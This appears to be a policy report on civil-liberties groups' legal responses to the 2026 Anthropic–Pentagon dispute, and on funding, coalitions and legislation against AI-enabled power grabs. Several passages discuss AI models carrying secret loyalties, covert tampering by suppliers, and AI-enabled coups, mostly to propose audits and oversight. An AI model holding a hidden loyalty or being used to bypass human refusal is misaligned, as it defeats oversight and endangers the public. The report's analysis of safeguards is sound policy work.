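A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether civil-liberties groups would use their legal tools over advanced AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by shutting it out of military work. Several groups filed briefs within about a week of Anthropic's first court filing. Most defended privacy, free speech and legal limits on the executive. Few if any raised the danger that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

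### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, began working in 2024 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2025 they made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, the Pentagon accepted a usage policy that already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance.

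In September 2025 the Pentagon first insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic offered to relax all but two of its restrictions. It defended those two by arguing that Claude could make a mistake that killed soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with huge amounts of data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he didn't, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to take Claude for its own use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

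The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. On 4 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The formal notice arrived later that day.

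Most of these details come from Anthropic, which naturally presents itself as the reasonable party. Michael thought Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military and might disable or secretly alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude once the military ran it on a partner's platform.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and changed some of the wording after public backlash. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says the revised contract still relied on the standard "consistent with applicable law". It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting the deal was "rushed".

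### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington on 9 March and also sued in California.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A law specific to the Defense Department | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked the label on 26 March | The court left the label in place but sped up the case |
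| Main ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, on 25 September |
| Latest status | Ruling in effect in late September | Request for rehearing pending in late November |

Lin found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one government win was enough to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

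The Washington case depended on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law covers the danger that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hidden, hostile acts like those it feared from the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese company Huawei. The law normally gives a company 30 days to respond before the government acts. The Pentagon relied on an emergency exception, even though Hegseth had ordered the military to keep using Claude for months.

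The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that an honest, open restriction was not the kind of risk the law covered.

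The Pentagon's concern has some basis, since a company that could secretly change military AI would be well placed to plant a secret loyalty in it. But Anthropic announced its restrictions before anyone relied on its AI for a disputed use. Independent audits would address hidden changes more directly than punishing a supplier for refusing openly.

The ruling could also discourage a useful safeguard, military AI that refuses unlawful orders. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might label a company a supply-chain risk too if it builds in such refusals without the Pentagon's agreement. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring all suppliers to build them in.

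On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided in the most recent reports, from late November. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the September ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using it.

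### Privacy and surveillance

Civil-liberties groups took part mainly by filing amicus briefs, which offer the court arguments or information from people outside the case. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed a joint brief in Washington on 16 March. Seven lawyers from the two organizations signed the brief, which was about 6,500 words long. It took far less work than a lawsuit, but it shows that groups already busy with other cases could respond quickly to an AI dispute.

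The brief accompanying ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains why "all lawful uses" could include mass surveillance. Government agencies buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. One Pentagon agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying US smartphone location data for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. AI could attach names to anonymous phone records, then combine them with people's web browsing and social media posts far faster than human analysts could.

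The main federal law on stored communications, passed in 1986, limits what data the government can demand from communications providers, but it doesn't cover purchases from data brokers. The Pentagon also takes a narrow view of a 2018 Supreme Court decision that generally requires police to get a warrant for a person's past phone locations. A contract that requires only legal compliance would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

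The ACLU and CDT also warn that government lawyers sometimes decide in secret what the law allows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, they approved a warrantless wiretapping program, and the public learned of their legal reasoning only years later. A law-following AI that relied on the executive's secret legal opinions might approve orders it was supposed to refuse.

The two groups come closest to discussing power grabs when they call AI-driven mass surveillance a "mortal threat" to the freedoms on which democracy depends. They also quote Amodei's warning that AI could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". But the brief says autonomous weapons are beyond its scope, so it doesn't discuss what would happen if a leader with such weapons no longer needed soldiers.

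### Speech and retaliation

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the libertarian Cato Institute and others in a brief on the First Amendment. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the coalition's two main arguments, that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions and that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejected would be compelled speech. In a statement, EFF agreed with Anthropic that the government may not coerce a private company into rewriting its code to serve government ends. The coalition filed another brief in California in June (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, 2026).

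The retaliation argument would be valuable if a president were trying to acquire obedient AI, because it protects companies that refuse his demands. The compelled-speech argument could also weaken safeguards. If courts treat Claude's output as Anthropic's own speech, another company might use the same reasoning to challenge a law requiring its models to refuse to help with a coup. Civil-liberties lawyers who support both free speech and law-following AI would need to decide where free-speech protection for AI output ends.

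A separate coalition of the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Tech Justice Law Project supported neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon. The groups argued that the military's use of Claude was already illegal because it gave people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful. They accused both of war crimes, including in US strikes during the war in Iran. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), the groups say Anthropic objects to full autonomy but overlooks the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. A later brief by Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations (2026), also supporting neither party, listed lawyers from the Abolitionist Law Center and the Center for Constitutional Rights.

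### Executive power and the missing argument about coups

Several other briefs dealt with abuse of power. The Democracy Defenders Fund represented 149 former judges appointed by both parties. The judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, saw the label as part of a campaign to punish dissent by unions, law firms, universities and others. Nearly two dozen former senior military officials warned that civilian leaders were misusing national-security powers for "retribution".

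These arguments would help against a president who was weakening checks on his power. But they don't depend on what AI can do, and would apply equally if Anthropic made some other product.

Autonomous weapons are much closer to Forethought's scenarios. But Anthropic defended its restriction on them by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, and nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees made a similar argument in their own brief. A group of Catholic theologians supported limits for moral reasons. The reliability argument will weaken as the technology improves, even though more reliable weapons would be more useful in a coup.

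Amodei had made the argument about power himself two months earlier, in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* calls this his main concern about such weapons and strategic AI advisers. The ACLU and CDT cited the same essay, but only on surveillance.

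Lawyers had good reason to leave coups out of their briefs. The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had followed procurement law and respected free speech, and a prediction about robot armies would have done little to help them decide. The briefs are therefore better evidence of which arguments the lawyers thought would win than of what they worry about.

Stead and Hobbs, who work in the dedicated field, describe the dispute as a "warning shot" for how AI-driven power concentration could develop. But none of the six organizations on 80,000 Hours' list is among the supporters Anthropic named in April in the Washington case. Protect Democracy and the Rutherford Institute are also absent, although both have warned about software replacing officials who might refuse orders. Anthropic's list covers only one court and predates the later briefs, so these absences don't show that the organizations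 stayed silent.

The Institute for Progress, Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation, all AI policy groups, supported Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed two days after Anthropic sued, accepts that the Pentagon needs substantial power to deal with supply-chain risks, but argues that Congress defined those risks in technical terms and set procedures for using that power. A group could therefore defend a check on the executive without opposing military use of AI.

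The briefs also show how warnings about AI can backfire. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Civil-liberties groups that emphasize how dangerous AI could become should expect officials to use the same point to justify more government control.

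### Company rules or legislation?

Amodei's essay also called for new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties from AI. He considered it completely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against its own people, though he supported using the same tools against foreign autocracies. He wrote that the Fourth Amendment already forbids mass surveillance in the United States, but that AI could create situations existing law was not designed to handle. The ACLU and CDT are more pessimistic about current protections, and their examples of data purchases suggest they are right.

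The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks have accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to influence regulation. The Decoder points to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a technology company whose products immigration agents use to track down migrants, and argues that Anthropic could end up strengthening autocracy at home. These criticisms are reasons to closely examine any law Anthropic proposes, but they don't make its usage policy an adequate substitute for legislation.

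Common Dreams asks whether Americans' basic rights should "depend on the terms of service of powerful technology companies". It praises Anthropic's refusal but points out that OpenAI took the company's place. Anthropic's own brief gives another reason to doubt that company terms can protect those rights, because once the military runs Claude through a partner's platform, Anthropic can't see how people are using it or enforce the usage policy.

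A company also decides for itself how far its promises extend. The ACLU and CDT cite reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under a foreign-intelligence law, even though that data may include Americans' messages. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but Common Dreams cites reporting by *The Guardian* that immigration authorities more than tripled the data they stored on Microsoft's cloud in six months, to nearly 1,400 terabytes. Microsoft said it did not believe the authorities were conducting mass surveillance. The amount of data doesn't prove that they were, but an outside inspector with legal access could find out.

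Legislation could bind every supplier and continue to apply after a company changed its mind or lost its contract. A court or independent auditor would still need to check compliance, because officials could otherwise interpret the new rules in secret, as they did the old ones. The ACLU and CDT would be well suited to drafting these limits and defending them in court.

Civil-liberties groups may have public support. In a poll sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, 76 percent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens, according to Common Dreams. The article paraphrases the question and doesn't report the sample size. If the question used words such as "force" and "unrestricted", it would have encouraged people to object. The result suggests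 that surveillance could be a good subject for a campaign, but it doesn't show what people think about who should command military AI.

### The White House accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September, four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no one can enforce it in court. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Gizmodo reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it.

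The accord and the force could both affect the risk of AI-enabled power grabs. Under the accord, a company could still limit what its outside auditor saw, since the company has no legal obligation to cooperate. The force could make a corporate coup harder, but it could also make a self-coup easier if its leader answers only to the president.

Civil-liberties and democracy groups' responses to these announcements are much harder to establish than their responses to the Anthropic case, where a public docket records who filed, when, and for which side. No comparable record exists for the accord, and no joint response on the scale of the briefs appears to have followed. The midterms were five weeks away, and many of these groups were busy with election cases. A voluntary promise also gave them no obvious client to represent or order to challenge.

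Anthropic, by contrast, had already suffered a clear injury, could pay for its own lawyers and had a free-speech claim that these groups knew how to support. Their response shows that the groups will act quickly in a dispute over advanced AI when the government moves openly against someone, but not whether they would investigate a company whose systems had a hidden loyalty, or oppose a president whom every AI company had agreed to serve.

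From January, Democratic committee chairs can give the groups a forum for questions about the accord. They could ask each company who audits it, whether the auditor can examine models used only internally, and what happens if the auditor finds something the chief executive wants to hide. They could also ask Clayton who, besides the president, will see what his force learns.

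## Why joint work is hard, and what past coalitions achieved

Civil-liberties groups and AI specialists could press for the same answers in a congressional hearing without trusting one another. Longer projects are harder because the partners have to agree on whose money to take, whom to watch and how soon the danger might arrive. Still, in 2025 well over a hundred organizations with little else in common jointly opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

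### Distrust between AI ethics and AI safety groups

AI ethics groups mostly work on present harms such as bias and surveillance, while AI safety groups focus on catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. Funders divide along the same line, according to the Packard Foundation report. One interviewee said that for people who are losing jobs to AI or suffering from its biases, an AI takeover may not seem meaningfully different from what is already happening. Another wanted all of philanthropy to be "AGI-pilled", or convinced that artificial general intelligence is coming.

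Some of the distrust comes from a fear that distant risks distract from present ones, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction in public opinion. The two camps share some goals, including corporate accountability and better testing of AI systems, and they have campaigned together. In May 2025, Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of media, Encode, a youth-led group concerned with AI safety, and two other groups led 77 organizations against the federal ban (Common Sense Media, 2025).

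Nobody had to change their mind about existential risk to sign. Several people told the Packard Foundation researchers that funders shouldn't push groups into agreement, and one said too much collaboration among funders had caused groupthink and left less money for good projects. An alliance on one law or one set of records is therefore more realistic than a merged movement.

### Suspicion of money from the AI industry

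A civil-liberties group may also doubt that AI specialists are independent of the companies they study. One Packard Foundation interviewee complained that industry had taken over conferences that once welcomed radical criticism and now used them for "ethics washing". Some large donors in effective altruism have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, later went to work at Anthropic.

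The two funders with public grant programs on AI-driven power concentration treat companies as a threat. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* warns of corporations with more power than elected governments. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns that a small group inside an AI company could secretly compromise its models. A partner could hold either funder to these statements, though they don't prove that the funder would support an investigation of a company its donors had invested in.

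A partner could also ask for written protections, such as disclosure of the donors' shareholdings and a right to publish without the funder's approval. Longview Philanthropy already requires for-profit grantees to release their results publicly before using them internally or commercially, with an exception for security, and nonprofit partners could ask for a similar guarantee. A group that still worried about its reputation could take the specialists' advice and pay for the work itself.

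### President, company or foreign state?

People who agree that someone might use AI to seize power can still disagree about who. Maréchal thinks the culprits are already at work, and she names Trump and the heads of several large technology companies. She calls it "appeasement at best" to carry on with technology policy as if nothing had changed. Someone who shares her view will find it hard to join a coalition with Trump's supporters.

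Forethought worries about presidents and company leaders alike, while Longview Philanthropy also considers foreign governments. One of Longview's priorities is for allied democracies to build more computing capacity to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. That makes sense if the main threat is foreign, but a president or chief executive trying to seize power at home could end up controlling the extra capacity.

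The partners don't have to settle this if they choose safeguards that work against all three. Suppose Congress required independent auditors to inspect military AI for hidden loyalties and report to both parties. The audits could expose tampering by a president's allies, a company or a foreign spy. A law that let the president replace the leaders of an AI company would not protect against all three. Choosing safeguards this way suits lawyers drafting a bill better than people running a public campaign, who usually need to say whom they are against.

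### Tax law and the appearance of partisanship

Most US charities operate under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates for public office. They may still criticize officials, sue them and publish research about them, and they may lobby within limits. Under one optional test, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spent $5 million a year on its mission could spend $400,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators.

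These rules allow a lot of work on AI-enabled power grabs. A charity could sue over a president's AI system or publish a model contract without using any of its lobbying allowance. Many larger groups, including the ACLU, also have a sister organization that can lobby without a fixed limit, although donors can't deduct their gifts to it. The main legal danger is tying the issue to a candidate, for instance by telling voters that only one party will stop a coup.

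Funders can be stricter than the law. Longview Philanthropy excluded proposals that were partisan or aimed at influencing elections, and asked applicants to show they understood how their work might become politicized. A lawsuit against the sitting president isn't partisan under tax law, but a cautious grantmaker might still reject it.

A group that regularly sues the president has a harder time managing its reputation. It could let others speak first. MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) held a press conference at which Republican state lawmakers spoke against the proposed ban on state AI laws. Advocates could also write a rule that takes effect in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. Neither party could then be sure whose president the rule would restrain, though the country would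 go without it for two years.

### Different time horizons and vocabulary

Longview Philanthropy thinks hard-to-reverse steps toward extreme power concentration could happen within five years. It wants projects that produce something useful in months, and expected its grants to cover 6 to 18 months. Litigators often need longer, as the SAVE and Idaho Medicaid cases showed. Longview will consider longer projects and larger renewals, but a legal group can't responsibly take on a client if the money may run out before the appeal.

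People also imagine very different things when they hear the same words. One Packard Foundation interviewee said that people they ask to consider superhuman AI tend to picture something like ChatGPT "but a bit better". Some interviewees, when asked about "the field", replied, "What field?" A funder complained that academics hadn't agreed on the definitions and methods they needed to have one conversation.

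Partners could avoid both problems by agreeing on which events would prompt them to act, instead of agreeing on dates. They might decide to act if an agency replaced all the lawyers who review its surveillance requests with software, or if a company stopped telling its own board who could change its models. Someone who doubts that superhuman AI is coming could still want to know about either event. The partners would have to choose events that outsiders can observe, because they couldn't respond to one that only the plotters saw.

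### Two grant programs

The Future of Life Institute ran the $4 million grant program that 80,000 Hours knew of. It reviewed applications from July 2024, expected most projects to need $100,000 to $500,000, and funded 13.

The recipients include the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the California news organization CalMatters, which both planned to investigate AI companies' influence. Formation Research planned to forecast how power might become permanently locked in. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Institute for Law & AI planned a framework for weighing national security in antitrust cases. The nonprofit CAIS planned to seek research on safeguards that people can't easily strip from open AI models, and the research institute Mila planned to test defenses against AI manipulation of online debate. Other projects include a review of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance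 and an index of the risks under different kinds of government.

OpenMined's project was by far the most expensive of those with a known price. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* page lists the amount as $1,661,750, about 42 percent of the program's maximum. The money paid for a prototype that lets news organizations and other data owners keep control of their content and charge AI companies for using it. The prototype might reduce the companies' economic power but would do little to stop a president from acquiring obedient software.

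None of the organizations named here is a rule-of-law litigator, an election-protection group or a civil-liberties organization. Such groups were eligible, since the program was open to nonprofits and civil society. But the Future of Life Institute warned against projects that simply put more effort into existing ways of preventing concentrated power, which may have discouraged groups whose main tools are lawsuits and legislation.

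Longview Philanthropy's 2026 request for proposals suits such groups better. Longview says defenses don't have to be specific to AI, because many checks and balances apply generally. It offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and shorter career grants for people moving into the field. Applications closed on 2 July. Longview hoped to attract, among others, lawyers who could develop model legislation or theories for lawsuits, and former civil servants with ideas for reforming how governments buy AI.

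Its twelve priority areas were foundational research, monitoring, secret loyalties, company policies, law-following AI, oversight of government AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, political economy, AI tools for citizens, computing capacity in democracies, and building the field. Democracy and civil-liberties groups' experience is most relevant to monitoring, oversight of government AI, and mass surveillance. Longview suggests requiring agencies to keep the logs of their AI systems as official records. That could make records requests much more useful, because a log might show what an official told the system to do.

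Longview does not appear to have announced any awards, so it is too early to say whether democracy groups won any or whether many applied.

Established groups have other sources of money. Humanity AI, a joint initiative of several foundations, announced more than $18 million in grants, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and CDT, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. In March 2026, the MacArthur Foundation promised $100 million to nonpartisan groups that defend elections, civil rights and the rule of law, according to its *Committing $100 Million to Protect Democracy*. Four percent of that commitment would match the Future of Life Institute's entire program. So the money for a serious effort exists, but a democracy funder would have to decide that AI-enabled power grabs are part of its job.

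### Three coalitions

#### The federal ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. More than 140 organizations, including groups of tech workers, teachers and artists, asked House leaders to reject the ban, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The House passed the bill anyway.

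The opposition grew as the bill reached the Senate. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported that more than 50 civil rights groups sent their own letter in June. So did a group of state legislators made up of 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. MacKenzie says ARI helped organize the legislators and a coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups. The legal blog Inside Privacy also lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

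Opponents of the 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation had different reasons for opposing it. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected to federal overreach and worried about children's privacy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The few Republican senators who broke with their party talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

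Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned against the ban, called the vote a major victory for advocates, state lawmakers and parents. The vote was also a defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the ban a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

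But the margin exaggerates the coalition's power. If every Democrat opposed the ban, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. The day before the vote, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz had agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for some state laws. The coalition objected, the deal collapsed, and Blackburn co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. Once the ban was sure to fail, even Cruz voted against it.

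The Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Blackburn instrumental in the result. She had her own reasons to abandon the deal, since Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The coalition may have made it easier for her, but nobody can show that she would have kept the deal without the coalition.

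The alliance lasted beyond the vote. In November 2025, more than 250 organizations opposed an attempt to add a similar ban to a defense bill (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025), and that attempt also failed. A year later, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia and the head of the privacy group EPIC were still arguing against broad federal preemption on the same panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

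Keeping the states' power to regulate AI didn't guarantee good regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

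#### OpenAI's restructuring

The campaigns over OpenAI are more relevant to power grabs because they concerned who would control a leading AI company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business.

In April 2025, two groups of critics appealed to state attorneys general, who supervise charities, over OpenAI's planned restructuring. More than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked California to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a separate letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, law professors, Nobel laureates and others asked California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge of the company. The California groups were concerned largely with money that belonged to the public, and the former employees with who would control very powerful AI, but both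 could ask the attorneys general to enforce charity law.

OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, saying it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. That October, the attorneys general let it complete a revised restructuring. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. But the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and mostly the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit might be a weak check in practice.

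The critics deserve some credit, since OpenAI itself mentioned civic leaders. But the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the plan, and Musk was already suing over it. We have no good way to tell how much each contributed. The campaign also created legal burdens for several critics, including Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, whom OpenAI subpoenaed as part of its legal fight with Musk.

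#### Government purchases of personal data

Left-wing and right-wing groups have worked together against surveillance for years. The ACLU and Demand Progress joined the conservative groups FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity in supporting the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It covers the purchases that the ACLU and CDT warned about in the Anthropic case, though it isn't specifically about AI.

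The House passed the bill in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats. The Biden administration opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. The same month, a proposal to make agents get a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The coalition stayed together because its members distrusted warrantless searches under presidents of either party, but the security agencies also had supporters in both parties.

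| | State AI laws | OpenAI | Data purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | More than 130 advocacy groups, 260 state legislators and many state officials | More than 50 California groups; a separate letter from former employees and scholars | Civil-liberties groups of the left and right |
| Demand | Remove the ten-year ban | Keep the nonprofit in control | Stop agencies from buying data to avoid court orders |
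| Result | Senate removed the ban | Nonprofit kept formal control | Passed the House only |
| Coalition's part in the result | Probably helped; Blackburn's change of mind was crucial | Probably helped; attorneys general had the legal power | Helped pass the bill in one chamber |
| What held it together | A threat to existing state laws | Charity law | Distrust of warrantless searches |

Two of these coalitions were defending something that already existed, and each found officials with the power to keep it. Most safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs would be new, like the limit on data purchases, so advocates should expect a harder fight than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. They might do better to prepare an alternative and wait for a specific threat, such as a proposal to let AI approve surveillance requests without human review.

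### Four ways to work together

#### A funded specialist inside an existing group

An organization could hire someone who understands advanced AI to work only on preventing power grabs. A lawyer or engineer would cost a US group roughly $150,000 to $250,000 a year with benefits and office costs, near the low end of Longview's typical grants. Smaller sums can pay for part-time research. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* describes eight projects that received up to $70,000 each, including one on the political economy of military AI. The fund had 201 applicants, so finding interested people may be easier than finding the money to pay them.

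The specialist could read the contracts and court filings the group already handles and notice when one raised a larger danger. Protect Democracy's *AI for Democracy Action Lab*, for example, aims to bring together software engineers and legal experts. A new hire there could examine whether the government's AI contracts let anyone tamper with the systems unnoticed.

The most likely failure is that the specialist would spend most of their time on deepfakes and chatbots, because colleagues and reporters would have urgent questions about them. The grant might then end after 18 months having produced little. The group and its funder could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on one product, such as a model contract for government AI, and by planning for at least three years of work.

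#### Shared monitoring

Several groups could keep a shared record of how governments and AI companies are using their power. The Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) page lists a $350,000 grant for that project, part of it for tracking AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. A national record of AI contracts, staff cuts and changes to company policies would probably cost at least as much every year, because someone would have to keep it up to date.

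Longview Philanthropy wants monitors to watch for secret agreements, government pressure on AI companies, and changes in how agencies use AI. Anti-corruption groups could check contracts, privacy lawyers could read agency notices, and AI specialists could judge which changes mattered. These groups and experts wouldn't have to agree on whether the president or a company was more dangerous. A shared record of their findings would give them the evidence to settle some of their disagreements.

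Monitoring would fail if nobody acted on the findings, or if the most dangerous systems were secret. The partners could decide in advance who would file a lawsuit, brief a committee or call a reporter after each kind of discovery. They would also need a rule for uncertain cases, because people would soon stop reading their reports if they repeatedly warned of coups that didn't happen.

#### Jointly drafted legislation

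Drafting a bill takes months of work by lawyers and technical experts, and persuading legislators to pass it can take years. The direct cost could still be modest if several groups each lent one person for part of the week. A law would achieve more than the other three options because it could bind every company and agency.

A new House group could help find sponsors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican. According to Keith, Fiefia also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers on their staff would get legal protection.

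Even if such a bill passes, it can fail in several ways, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill written by a Republican and a Democrat, would, as introduced, stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state would then probably be unable to require every developer to check its models for secret loyalties. But the bill leaves states free to set terms for the AI they buy, so a state could still require the check in its own contracts.

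Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, now wants to let stronger state laws stand, which would be better for state experiments. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed, and Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without him. Advocates may therefore have to choose between a stronger bill and a bipartisan one. A bill without Republican support is unlikely to become law before the Republican president's term ends in January 2029.

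#### Scenario exercises with coup scholars

In a scenario exercise, participants play officials, soldiers, executives and protesters, and respond to a crisis as it develops. A two-day exercise for 30 people might cost $50,000 to $100,000, mostly for travel, staff and preparation. That would make it the cheapest of the four options to try once.

Coup scholars could test whether the takeover scenarios that AI specialists devise are realistic. They might ask which commanders would have to cooperate, and what those commanders would believe about one another. The specialists could then say which of the commanders AI might replace, and the lawyers would learn how early they had to act. In its call for collaborators, Forethought sought experts on democratic backsliding, among others, and offered them funding, introductions to other experts and visits to its Oxford offices.

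Outsiders may see such an exercise as a plot, as happened with the Transition Integrity Project. In June 2020, the project brought together more than 100 people, including former officials of both parties, to simulate a disputed presidential election. Trump's supporters cited the published report as evidence that his opponents were planning a coup, even though well-known Republicans had taken part. An exercise about an AI-enabled coup could attract the same accusation, and a detailed account of it might also give ideas to someone considering a coup.

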